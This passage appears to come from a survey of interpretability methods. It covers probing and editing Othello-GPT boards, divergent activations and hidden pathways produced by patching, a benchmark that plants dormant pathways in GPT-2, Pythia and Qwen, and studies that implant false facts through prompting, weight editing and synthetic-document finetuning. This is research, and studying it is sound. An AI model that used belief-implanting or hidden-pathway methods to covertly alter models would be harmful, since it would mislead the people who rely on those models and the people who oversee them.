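Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to predict the state of each square from the activations, with error rates as low as 1.7%. To change a disc's colour, they adjusted the activations at the last move in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour, and repeated this at each later layer. They then compared the model's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ moves that would be legal on the edited board. They counted as errors both the legal moves missing from the predictions and the illegal moves among them, so each wrong prediction counts twice.

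They tested 1,000 edits to boards that a legal game could reach and 1,000 to boards that none could. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later got similar results by adding a single vector at each layer:

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a colour, reachable board (nonlinear probe) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
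| Change a colour, unreachable board (nonlinear probe) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a colour (added vector) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc (added vector) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Removing a disc always contradicts the list of moves, because each move adds exactly one disc to the four at the start. After 20 moves, for example, there must be 24 discs.

The simpler edit worked because Nanda and colleagues probed for a different variable. Linear probes for black and white had reached only about 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99.6%. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn. A linear probe can't combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is in this way, even if the activations represent both linearly. A failed probe or edit may therefore mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong variable.

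### One model, two sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each model on a mix of standard Othello and one variant. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, the starting position is different, and players may move next to any of their own discs. Vectors from probes trained on one game edited boards in the other almost as well as vectors from that game's own probes. The models seem to share one representation of the board for both games, even though the same moves can lead to different boards.

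Some lists of moves are legal in both games, so the model must infer which game it is reading. The two variants differed here. With the first variant, many lists stay ambiguous for a long time, and the model kept track of both possible boards. Steering a small circuit in the middle layers changed which rules the model applied. Among moves legal in only one game, those legal in standard Othello received 48% of the probability without steering, 68% after steering towards standard Othello, and 1% after steering towards the variant.

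In the variant with disappearing discs, only about 19 games out of the 20 million in training would still look like possible games of standard Othello after ten moves. Given an ambiguous list of moves like this, the model treated it as standard Othello. Probes in layer 5 recovered the standard board with about 99% accuracy, but the variant's board with only 67%.

This resembles a text that the model would treat as false. The moves are compatible with the variant, but the model interprets them as the more likely game. Steering towards the variant in layer 2 raised the accuracy for the variant's board to 77%. It also made the predicted moves fit the variant much better early in the game, though less so later. The intervention thus moved the model partway towards an interpretation it doesn't normally use, and the model itself computed some of the consequences for the board.

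### Decodable but not editable

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) show that whether an experimenter can change a state that a probe can read depends on what the model has learned to predict. Othello-GPT could suggest that every such state can be changed. They call a model editable if changing its internal state gives the same prediction as making that change in a simulator of the game. They trained the same type of transformer on four versions of Othello and compared three ways of editing it. Let $z$ be the activations, $s^*$ the desired board and $f(z)=Wz+b$ a linear probe.

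- The linear edit makes the smallest change that moves the probe's reading to the desired board, scaled by a factor $\alpha$. It is $z^* = z + \alpha W^{+}(s^* - f(z))$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, the nearest thing to undoing it.
- The gradient edit adjusts the activations in many small steps to satisfy a nonlinear probe, as in the original Othello-GPT experiment.
- The inverse map is a small network $g$ trained to predict activations from boards. The edit discards the old vector at one layer and writes in $z^* = g(s^*)$.

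None of the three learns from examples of successful edits, so they have less room than distributed alignment search to fit the desired result. To score an edit, the researchers looked at the squares where legality should change. If $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the prediction's distances from the correct predictions before and after the change, then

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}}-d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}+d_{\text{new}}}$$

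A score of +1 means a perfect edit, and -1 means the model still predicts moves for the old board. A second score, Edit Fidelity, measures how much the edit improves the whole prediction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no improvement. The researchers count an edit as successful if it scores at least 0.4 on the first measure and 0.25 on the second.

The variants simplify the rules. "Adjacent" means players may place a disc next to any of their own discs, including diagonally. "No flips" means discs never change colour. The first two columns of numbers show how well a linear probe can read the board. A score of 0 matches always guessing the most common value, and 1 means no errors. The other columns give the Edit Index.

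| Rules | Probe on the list of moves | Probe on the model | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Adjacent, flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.35 | -0.06 | 0.66 |
| Adjacent, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | -0.23 | -0.96 | -0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | -0.95 | -0.97 | -0.93 |

In the last version, the probe decodes the board perfectly, but every edit fails. Every game in that version fills in the same checkerboard, so a disc's square determines its colour. The model can predict legal moves from which squares are occupied, without representing colour. The training data also never show which moves would be legal if a disc had the other colour.

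Under the criterion in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), a network has learned a representation of the world only if an equally simple function can't already read it from the input. The model without flips fails this criterion, because a linear probe reads the board from the list of moves as well as from the model. But the criterion doesn't predict whether an edit will work. With adjacent placement and no flips, legal moves do depend on colour, and the inverse map worked under narrower conditions.

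### Whether it matters that a board is reachable

The failures might occur because the boards are impossible. Without flips, there are 12 discs of each colour after 20 moves, so changing one disc's colour gives 13 and 11, which no game of that length produces. Brodjian and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

They first searched all possible games to find which edited boards were reachable. In standard Othello, 441 boards were reachable and 555 were not, and edits worked about equally well on both. The inverse map scored 0.83 on reachable boards and 0.79 on unreachable ones. The gap was larger with adjacent placement and flips, at 0.78 against 0.61.

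Then they changed two discs of opposite colours at once, which keeps the number of discs of each colour correct. With adjacent placement and no flips, the inverse map succeeded on reachable boards, with an Edit Index of 0.88 and a fidelity of 0.78. On unreachable boards, the index was 0.65 but the fidelity was only 0.08, because the edit moved the predictions for the intended squares in the right direction but made those for other squares worse.

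Finally, they trained the inverse map only on positions after 20 moves, instead of on positions from the whole game. It could then change single discs under the same rules, with an index of 0.86, although none of the resulting boards was reachable. So something other than impossibility had blocked these edits. The new map still worked after 18 or 22 moves but failed after 19 or 21, when the other player was about to move.

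Success on impossible boards is evidence for modularity. The discs in real games are correlated, and a joint code could rely on those correlations, like the code for Anna's two matching sets. If the later layers of the standard model relied on them, an edit that broke the pattern should have caused errors. Instead, the layers used the altered disc correctly along with the unaltered ones. Success on a possible board that never came up in training would be weaker evidence, since most boards from long random games are new to the model anyway.

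The evidence is limited because most edits changed a single disc, and whether a move is legal depends only on the discs in line with it. Predicting legal moves therefore never requires checking whether the whole board is possible. Modularity is also a matter of degree. The same architecture represented the discs as separable less reliably under simpler rules than under the standard ones, when a game could be predicted without fully working out the board.

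### Moving discs in Rayworld

Brodjian and colleagues' second environment, Rayworld, separates reading from editing in a different way. Two discs move in straight lines across a flat area. An observer sends out 128 rays, and each returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, so every frame is a single row of pixels. A transformer learned to predict the next frame. The experimenters then tried to make it predict the frame that would follow if one disc had been somewhere else.

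Both nonlinear and linear probes recovered the discs' positions and velocities accurately ($R^2$ = 0.97 and 0.87). Yet edits based on these probes failed, with an Edit Index of -0.10 for the linear edit and -0.16 for the gradient edit. The linear edit could make the probe's output match the desired position exactly while the predicted disc stayed where it was. Edits using the inverse map succeeded, with an Edit Index of 0.59 and a fidelity of 0.66.

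Here an equivalent input exists: the frames the observer would have seen if the disc had been moving towards its new position all along. The researchers ran the model on these frames and copied its last vector into the original run, which is ordinary activation patching. From the middle layers on, the patch scored about 0.9. The model could therefore predict the moved disc from a single overwritten vector. The probe-based edits had failed because they changed the wrong things.

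Outputs from the intermediate layers suggest why. When the researchers passed intermediate vectors straight to the output, a rough version of the next frame appeared after three of the eight layers and most of it after five. The model seems to shift recent frames and gradually draw the next one, without first computing the discs' two-dimensional positions. The inverse map apparently writes its edits in the form of this partly drawn frame. Consistent with this, probe-based edits worked better when the researchers described a disc by which rays it covered. With that description and only five rays, the gradient edit reached 0.60.

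So the experimenters set a board in standard Othello, but something closer to a picture in Rayworld. The inverse map's score doesn't distinguish between the two, which is why the comparisons between layers matter.

The edit to Rayworld was also short-lived. In 32 test cases, the inverse map scored 0.61 on the next frame but -0.63 one frame later, because the model read the original frames again and mostly returned to the old path. To make the change last, the researchers had to replace the earlier frames with the edited model's own predictions.

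### When prediction requires an editable state

Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences with the idea of a causal state, which comes from a theory of prediction called computational mechanics. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions about everything that could follow. If $x$ and $x'$ are the histories, $o$ the future observations and $u$ future inputs that the model doesn't choose, such as the angle of a camera, then

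$$x \sim x' \quad\text{if}\quad P(o\mid x,u)=P(o\mid x',u)\ \text{ for every possible } u$$

A model needs to keep only enough information to tell causal states apart. In the Othello version with a fixed checkerboard, it doesn't need to keep colour separately from the square. Under standard rules, it does need the colours, and working them out from the moves takes many steps, so it helps to compute the board once and use it for every prediction. The inverse map worked only at the fourth and fifth of the eight layers, where the model seems to hold this board.

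The formula also suggests that a model becomes more editable when more future inputs are possible, because it then has to distinguish more histories. The researchers tested this by showing each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint and revealing the next viewpoint only after the model had processed the current frame. One version of the model had to draw the next frame from the vector it had just computed. With eight rays, the linear edit's score rose from 0.21 to 0.55 and the gradient edit's from -0.07 to 0.42.

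The gain disappeared when the model could look back at all earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint. Language models can usually look back at earlier text too, so they have less need to build in advance a single record of the situation that an experimenter could edit. The exception is when the situation takes a lot of work to infer from the text, as it does in standard Othello.

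## When a spliced state gives the right answer by the wrong route

A spliced model can give exactly the answers an experimenter predicted through a computation that no ordinary text triggers. The argument from splices to separable parts would then fail at its third premise, that the model uses its ordinary computation. Whether the premise fails depends on how later layers respond to the spliced state. It isn't enough to show that ordinary text can't produce that state, because the same is true of almost every intervention.

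### How a swap leaves the natural distribution

The natural distribution is the range and pattern of activations that ordinary inputs produce, and a state that falls outside it is divergent. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates between two natural states can produce a divergent one. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, and the natural states fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. The donor is $c+u$ and the recipient is $c+v$, where neither $u$ nor $v$ is longer than $r$. Copying the donor's first coordinate into the recipient gives

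$$\hat h = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \|\hat h - c\|^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

Let $u=(r,0)$ and $v=(0,r)$, so that both points lie on the edge of the disc. The patched point is $c+(r,r)$, which is $\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=r\sqrt2$ from the centre, or about 1.41 times the radius.

Most other shapes have the same problem. If swaps never lead out of a region, an experimenter can pick, for each coordinate, any value it takes somewhere in the region. She can then start from a natural point with the first value and copy in the others one at a time. She never leaves the region, so it must contain the full combination. Swaps are therefore always safe only if every combination of these values occurs naturally. Among convex regions, which have no dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

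Copying a whole vector avoids the problem at the splice site, because the vector comes from a real run. But the vectors at all positions together form one long vector, and the splice replaces only part of it, so the full state can still have the same problem. The risk is lowest when the copied part fits with anything in the recipient, as in the cup experiment.

Grant and colleagues also checked three common methods: adding an average difference (as Feng and Steinhardt did with binding tags), rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. They compared altered and natural states using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another. With all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than a comparison sample of natural states was, even where the interventions changed behaviour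 as intended. The researchers stress that this difference doesn't make the methods invalid.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if later computation ignores it. The simplest case is a change $v$ that the next layer's weights $W$ cancel, so that

$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

Harmless divergence can also occur in a direction that the network uses. Suppose later layers depend on the exact value of $h_1$ but only on whether $h_2$ is positive. On ordinary inputs, $h_2$ is about 1 when $h_1$ is low and about 5 when $h_1$ is high. A swap that pairs $h_2=1$ with a high $h_1$ creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the later layers respond as they would if $h_2$ were 5.

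A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning computation that ordinary inputs never trigger but an intervention can, and so undermines the claim the experiment was meant to support. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations. A network makes a decision based on the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

On natural inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel and the decision depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. The recipient is $(1,1,1,1)$, which gives $y=1$, and the donor is $(3,3,-1,-1)$, which gives $y=-1$. Copying only $h_2$ produces $(1,3,1,1)$, which gives $y=-1$, the donor's output. An experimenter would conclude that $h_2$ carries the decision, although it has no net effect on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such perfectly balanced pairs are unlikely in practice.

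Steering can have the same problem, and it may affect only some inputs. In another of their networks, three units read four activations:

$$a_1=\max(0,\ 0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$
$$a_2=\max(0,\ h_2-0.5), \qquad a_3=\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if the three add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. The average difference between its A states and its B states is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. Adding this to each B state gives the last two rows:

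| State | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A state, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B state, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B state, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The steering vector turns both B states into A states. It changes the first through $a_3$, which is inactive on every natural input, and the second through a unit that natural A states also use.

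A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experimenter's tests don't reveal. Grant and colleagues extended this network with a third answer, "C", and an extra input from the context. The steered state still gives "A" when the extra input is low, but switches to "C" once that input passes 0.75, a level at which the network would not naturally answer "C". An experimenter who tested only low values would have missed the switch. Ruling out such effects completely would require testing every context.

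Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the experimenter claims. A hidden pathway matters if she claims that the model ordinarily gets the answer from a particular site, but not if she claims only that the site can control the answer.

### The dormant-subspace dispute

Hidden pathways became a prominent worry with Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which concerns patches along a single direction, such as those that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It computes $h=(x,0,x)$ and outputs

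$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first activation, $h_1$, varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, so patching it alone has no effect on the output. The second, $h_2$, could change the output but is dormant. It is always 0, so patching it alone just replaces 0 with 0. Only the third activation both varies with the input and affects the output.

Now patch along the direction halfway between them, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$. The two states differ by $(4,0,4)$, and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is $(2,2,0)$. The patched state is therefore

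$$(1,0,1)+(2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad y = 2\times 2 + 1 = 5$$

This is the donor's output, although $h_3$ never changed. The direction varies because it includes the disconnected activation, and it affects the output because it includes the dormant one.

Removing the direction from ordinary runs doesn't expose the problem. With $x=5$, removal turns $(5,0,5)$ into $(2.5,-2.5,5)$, and the output falls to 0, as it would if the network normally depended on this direction. So when Steele and colleagues removed a learned router and accuracy collapsed, that was weaker evidence than it seems that the model ordinarily uses the router.

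Makelov and colleagues argue that the MLP layers of real models have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 activations and then compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. They used DAS to look for the direction that encodes which of two names, such as John and Mary, came first. They searched an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and, for comparison, the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows what share of the logit difference favouring the right name each patch removed. Above 100%, the difference favours the wrong name on average.

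| What the researchers patched | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | -8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and copying the whole vector slightly helped the right answer. They even found a stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues consider it a safer site because everything computed earlier at that position has to pass through it. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" refers only to the three heads that do most of the work in this task, since no direction there is invisible to all later components.)

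They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the patch stopped working when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where patching had not located them. An edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

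Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accepted that such directions are common but rejected the word "illusion", and they made three main objections.

Wu and colleagues argued that removing the disconnected part also makes good directions fail the test. In the copying network, the right direction is $h_3$. Its connected part is $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and patching with this shortened vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. But patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length brings the output back to 5. The same happens with the misleading direction. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but direct calculation doesn't support this. Because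 this network has only one output, the test can't separate the two directions, so the example doesn't show much about how the test works in larger networks.

Their second objection was that the measure can show a large effect when behaviour doesn't change. Lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, halves the logit difference without affecting behaviour. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they took as a failure to find anything. Their point about the measure is true, but GPT-2's typical logit difference on this task is 3.5, so losing 46.7% of it would lower the odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with effects this large would together change the answer.

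The third objection seems strongest. In the experiment on facts, the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts, with the donor's answer as the target. A direction trained this way may not work for any other pair, and almost any direction that was trained successfully would fit the hypothesis that it returns the donor's answer. The experiment with names doesn't have this flaw, because the test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences.

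The remaining dispute was about what counts as a model's own representation. Wu and colleagues see the directions as facts about the geometry of activations, which a good method should discover. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the copying network the labels depend on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation can make the misleading direction look like the faithful one, but they reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. The third premise doesn't depend on whether "illusion" is the right word, because a direction that works only by producing an output the layer hardly ever produces on real text is poor evidence of how the model reads text.

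### Planting hidden pathways in real models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so researchers couldn't measure how well their checks work. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by building such pathways into four models: GPT-2 small, two sizes of Pythia (1.4B and 6.9B) and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit reads the activations $x$ at a later layer and computes

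$$a(x)=\max(0,\ u\cdot x-b)$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly higher than $u\cdot x$ ever gets on the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, but an intervention can push the activations over the threshold. To find out whether a successful intervention used the wrong route, Liu and Chen switch the added pathways off and see whether the answer flips back.

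The experiments covered 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks. One was subject-verb agreement, where "The keys near the cabinet" should be followed by "are". The other was choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

They scored each check by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the check gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-route success than to a randomly chosen right-route one. Suppose two wrong-route successes score 3 and 5, and two right-route ones score 2 and 4. The wrong-route score is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect check gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the check tends to give right-route successes the higher score.

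An obvious way to tell successes that used a planted pathway from genuine ones is to measure how far the altered activations are from natural activations. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46, depending on the model and type of pathway, so the successes that used a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. On the agreement task, neither distance had an AUROC above 0.62.

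Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger one. If so, the backward ranking partly reflects how they built the pathways, and naturally occurring ones might behave differently. A more basic weakness of a distance check is that it also responds to harmless divergence. In a small artificial network, distance thresholds that caught 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

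### Checking what happens after the splice

Liu and Chen's own check looks at the layers after the intervention. It has four steps:

1. Note the answer that the altered run gives.
2. Take ordinary runs with the same answer and record the normal range of each later MLP neuron.
3. Repeat the altered run, but force every later neuron to stay within its range.
4. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears.

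If $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit difference in the altered run and $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}}$ the difference after step 3, the score is

$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{typical size of LD in ordinary runs}}$$

Suppose the altered run has a logit difference of 3, clamping lowers it to -1, and the typical size is 4. The hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) score is then 1, which means the altered run's answer depended heavily on neurons being outside their normal ranges. Harmless divergence scores 0, because neurons that don't respond to a change stay within their ranges.

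This check had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, partly because that is what it is designed to detect. Liu and Chen treat these pathways as a sanity check and consider a fourth type more informative. It spreads its effect over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual. The AUROC for this type fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it was 0.54 on gender but 0.94 on agreement.

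A variant first moves each later layer's activations onto a surface fitted to similar natural activations. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. On the gender task, the AUROC was still 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. No existing check reliably detects a pathway made up of normal values in an abnormal combination, and splicing creates such combinations by design.

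### Learned directions and plain copies

The benchmark also shows that a search for a working direction tends to find hidden pathways when they exist. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the three easily visible types. On the gender task, the planted pathways supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On agreement, where the model's own signal is strong, the figure was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen.

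They also ran DAS without access to the direction it had originally found or the 32 directions along which activations vary most. It still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the gender examples, mostly through the planted pathways. High interchange intervention accuracy for a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

The results from models without planted pathways are more reassuring, especially for plain copying. Liu and Chen counted successes with an HPC score above 1. Copying a whole vector produced none in any model or task. For average differences and ordinary DAS, the rate was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and Pythia, and zero in Qwen. When they barred DAS from just the most variable direction in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This suggests that the model's genuine signal wasn't confined to a few directions and that restricted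 DAS had found more of it.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes scored above 1, both with one direction excluded (49 of 154) and with four excluded (47 of 155). On the gender task, the rates were 12% to 14%, from only about 70 successes each. Liu and Chen call the cases above 1 candidates for wrong-route successes, since nobody planted a pathway and later layers may have reacted to the clamping itself. They are still the best sign so far that a search can find an unused route in an unmodified model.

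The low rates are less informative about pathways that keep every neuron in range. In models with planted pathways, a score above 1 caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes of the visible types but at most 2.6% of the in-range type. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last position. Lookbacks and binding depend on attention between positions, so a splice that alters what a character believes could work through an unusual attention pathway and still pass the check.

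### Remedies

One way to avoid strange activations is to take all of them from real inputs. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Liu and Chen describe it as a way to keep tests within the natural distribution, whereas Grant and colleagues list it among the methods that deliberately create divergent states. Both descriptions can be right, because each replacement is a vector that some text produces at that site, but there may be no text that produces the combination, as with the coordinates in the disc example.

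Another option is to penalize divergence while learning the direction. Grant and colleagues did this with a training term that pulls each patched vector towards an average of natural vectors with the intended values. In the 7-billion-parameter model from the original Boundless DAS experiment, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, applying the penalty only to the relevant subspaces cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new cases. But Grant and colleagues warn that hidden pathways may still be active when the distance is smaller, and the results on planted pathways support that warning. The averages also require natural examples of the combined situation, which don't exist for cases such as an unreachable Othello board. Treating each variable separately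 might solve this problem.

Liu and Chen instead penalized unusual activity in later layers. On GPT-2's gender task, the share of successes that came mostly from visible planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate dropped only from 94-98% to 87-89%. The penalty steered the search back to the model's own mechanism. But when they excluded that mechanism, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from planted pathways. So the penalty helps if the model's own mechanism is available, but success under the penalty doesn't prove that the search found it. Nobody has tested this penalty on a larger model.

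An experimenter can also correct an altered state. According to Liu and Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on a language model's activations. They then used it to move steered activations back towards natural ones. This should remove obvious oddities where the state was altered, but it doesn't test what later layers do with the corrected activations.

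Such a correction can also undo part of the splice. In the disc example, the nearest natural point to $c+(r,r)$ is about $c+(0.71r,\,0.71r)$, which has neither the donor's first coordinate nor the recipient's second. How well a correction works also depends on how accurately it models the natural region. In the steering example, Grant and colleagues moved the first steered B state to the nearest mixture of the two A states, which turned off the hidden unit, and the answer was no longer "A". The corrected state, $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, is exactly halfway between two natural A states, but the network doesn't classify it as an A, so a point between natural states isn't always natural.

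Some researchers check whether a patch stays within natural variation. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, flags patches that are far from natural activations. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. This rule is risky because a splice that works as intended also has a large effect. The library uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, this measure's AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

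Kumaran and colleagues made a more careful check in their study of how Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence. They compared the changes their interventions made to each vector's direction and length with the differences between natural vectors. Restoring vectors, replacing them with averages and mild steering all stayed within the natural range. Stronger steering fell slightly outside it, although the researchers describe it as within range. Its cosine similarity to the original vector was 0.992 to 0.995, while 95% of natural pairs were above roughly 0.997. They report no such figures for the swaps between questions.

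The corruption shifted the vectors at the line break and at the control position, the token after it, by a similar amount, but only restoring the line break brought back any of the lost confidence (24.3%). General damage from unusual activations therefore can't explain the effect. A hidden pathway could still respond to the line break and not to the next token, and two summary numbers can't reveal an unusual combination among thousands of activations. Clamping the later neurons to their normal ranges would test for some of these pathways directly.

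## When a synthesized state counts as a belief

A splice can work through the model's ordinary computation and still change only what the model reports. Steele and colleagues found that a model called a red cup blue but still drew conclusions as if the cup were red. For a spliced state to count as a belief that the cup is blue, it has to change the model's inferences and plans as well as its answer to one question.

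Suppose a character in a story, Mara, wants to get from the kitchen to the garden. The story contains the phrase "the locked door to the garden", and the key is somewhere upstairs. A donor story is identical except that the phrase is "the open door to the garden". An experimenter copies the activations at "door" from the donor story into the model's run on the first story. When asked about the door, the model answers that it is open.

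### Four criteria and a locked door

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The criteria concern a model's general way of marking claims as true or false, so they need some adapting to apply to a single spliced belief.

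Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. The splice deliberately makes the representation false, so the criterion has to apply to how the overwritten activations behave in ordinary runs. In those runs, the activations at "door" should differ reliably between stories with open doors and stories with locked ones. Otherwise, it's unclear why overwriting them would change whether the model represents the door as open or locked.

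Coherence means that the represented beliefs are logically consistent and don't depend on wording. The spliced model should answer that the door is open, that it is not locked, and that the door is open and the key is upstairs. Coherence can be hard to achieve. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to read a model's beliefs about common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

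Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects. If the experimenter has found how the model represents doors as open, the same operation should work on a gate in another story. Herrmann and Levinstein want a broader uniformity, with one scheme for truth that covers doors, cities and numbers. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because a model could track the truth differently in each domain, which would be hard for researchers to read. A splice that fails this test might therefore still have changed what the model believes about one particular door.

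Use means that the model's output depends on the representation in the way it would depend on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a person leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an intervention makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should recommend the newspaper. In Mara's case, the experimenter can ask the model for the quickest way to the garden and what Mara should do next. The answers should send Mara through the door and have her stop looking for the key unless she needs it for something else. A splice that only made the word "open" more likely would probably fail both tests, because a good answer to either question needn't contain that word.

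As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, what a belief leads a model to do also depends on its goals. A model trying to deceive someone about the door would use the same belief to give the opposite answer. The experimenter should therefore compare the plans the model makes after the splice with those it makes after reading that the door is open. She also can't assume that changing how the model perceives a situation will change its behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) evaluated steering vectors by their effects on both a model's perception and its behaviour, and found that the two measures can disagree outright.

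We can also test whether the belief survives a challenge. This test isn't one of the four criteria, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time. But it matters for a splice because the recipient story still contains the word "locked". If a user replies "Are you sure? Read the story again", the model can attend to that word and change its answer.

### How deeply models hold implanted facts

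Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran tests like these on 24 false facts. They changed prompts and weights, not activations, so their results bear on splicing only by analogy. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and used facts of four kinds:

- blatant falsehoods, such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law"
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
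- false events from before the end of the model's training data
- false events from after it, which nothing in the training data contradicts.

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, then tried to implant the fact in three ways. For prompting, they had another model write 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they split the description into single sentences and applied AlphaEdit, a method that changes what a model associates with a subject. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that supported the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

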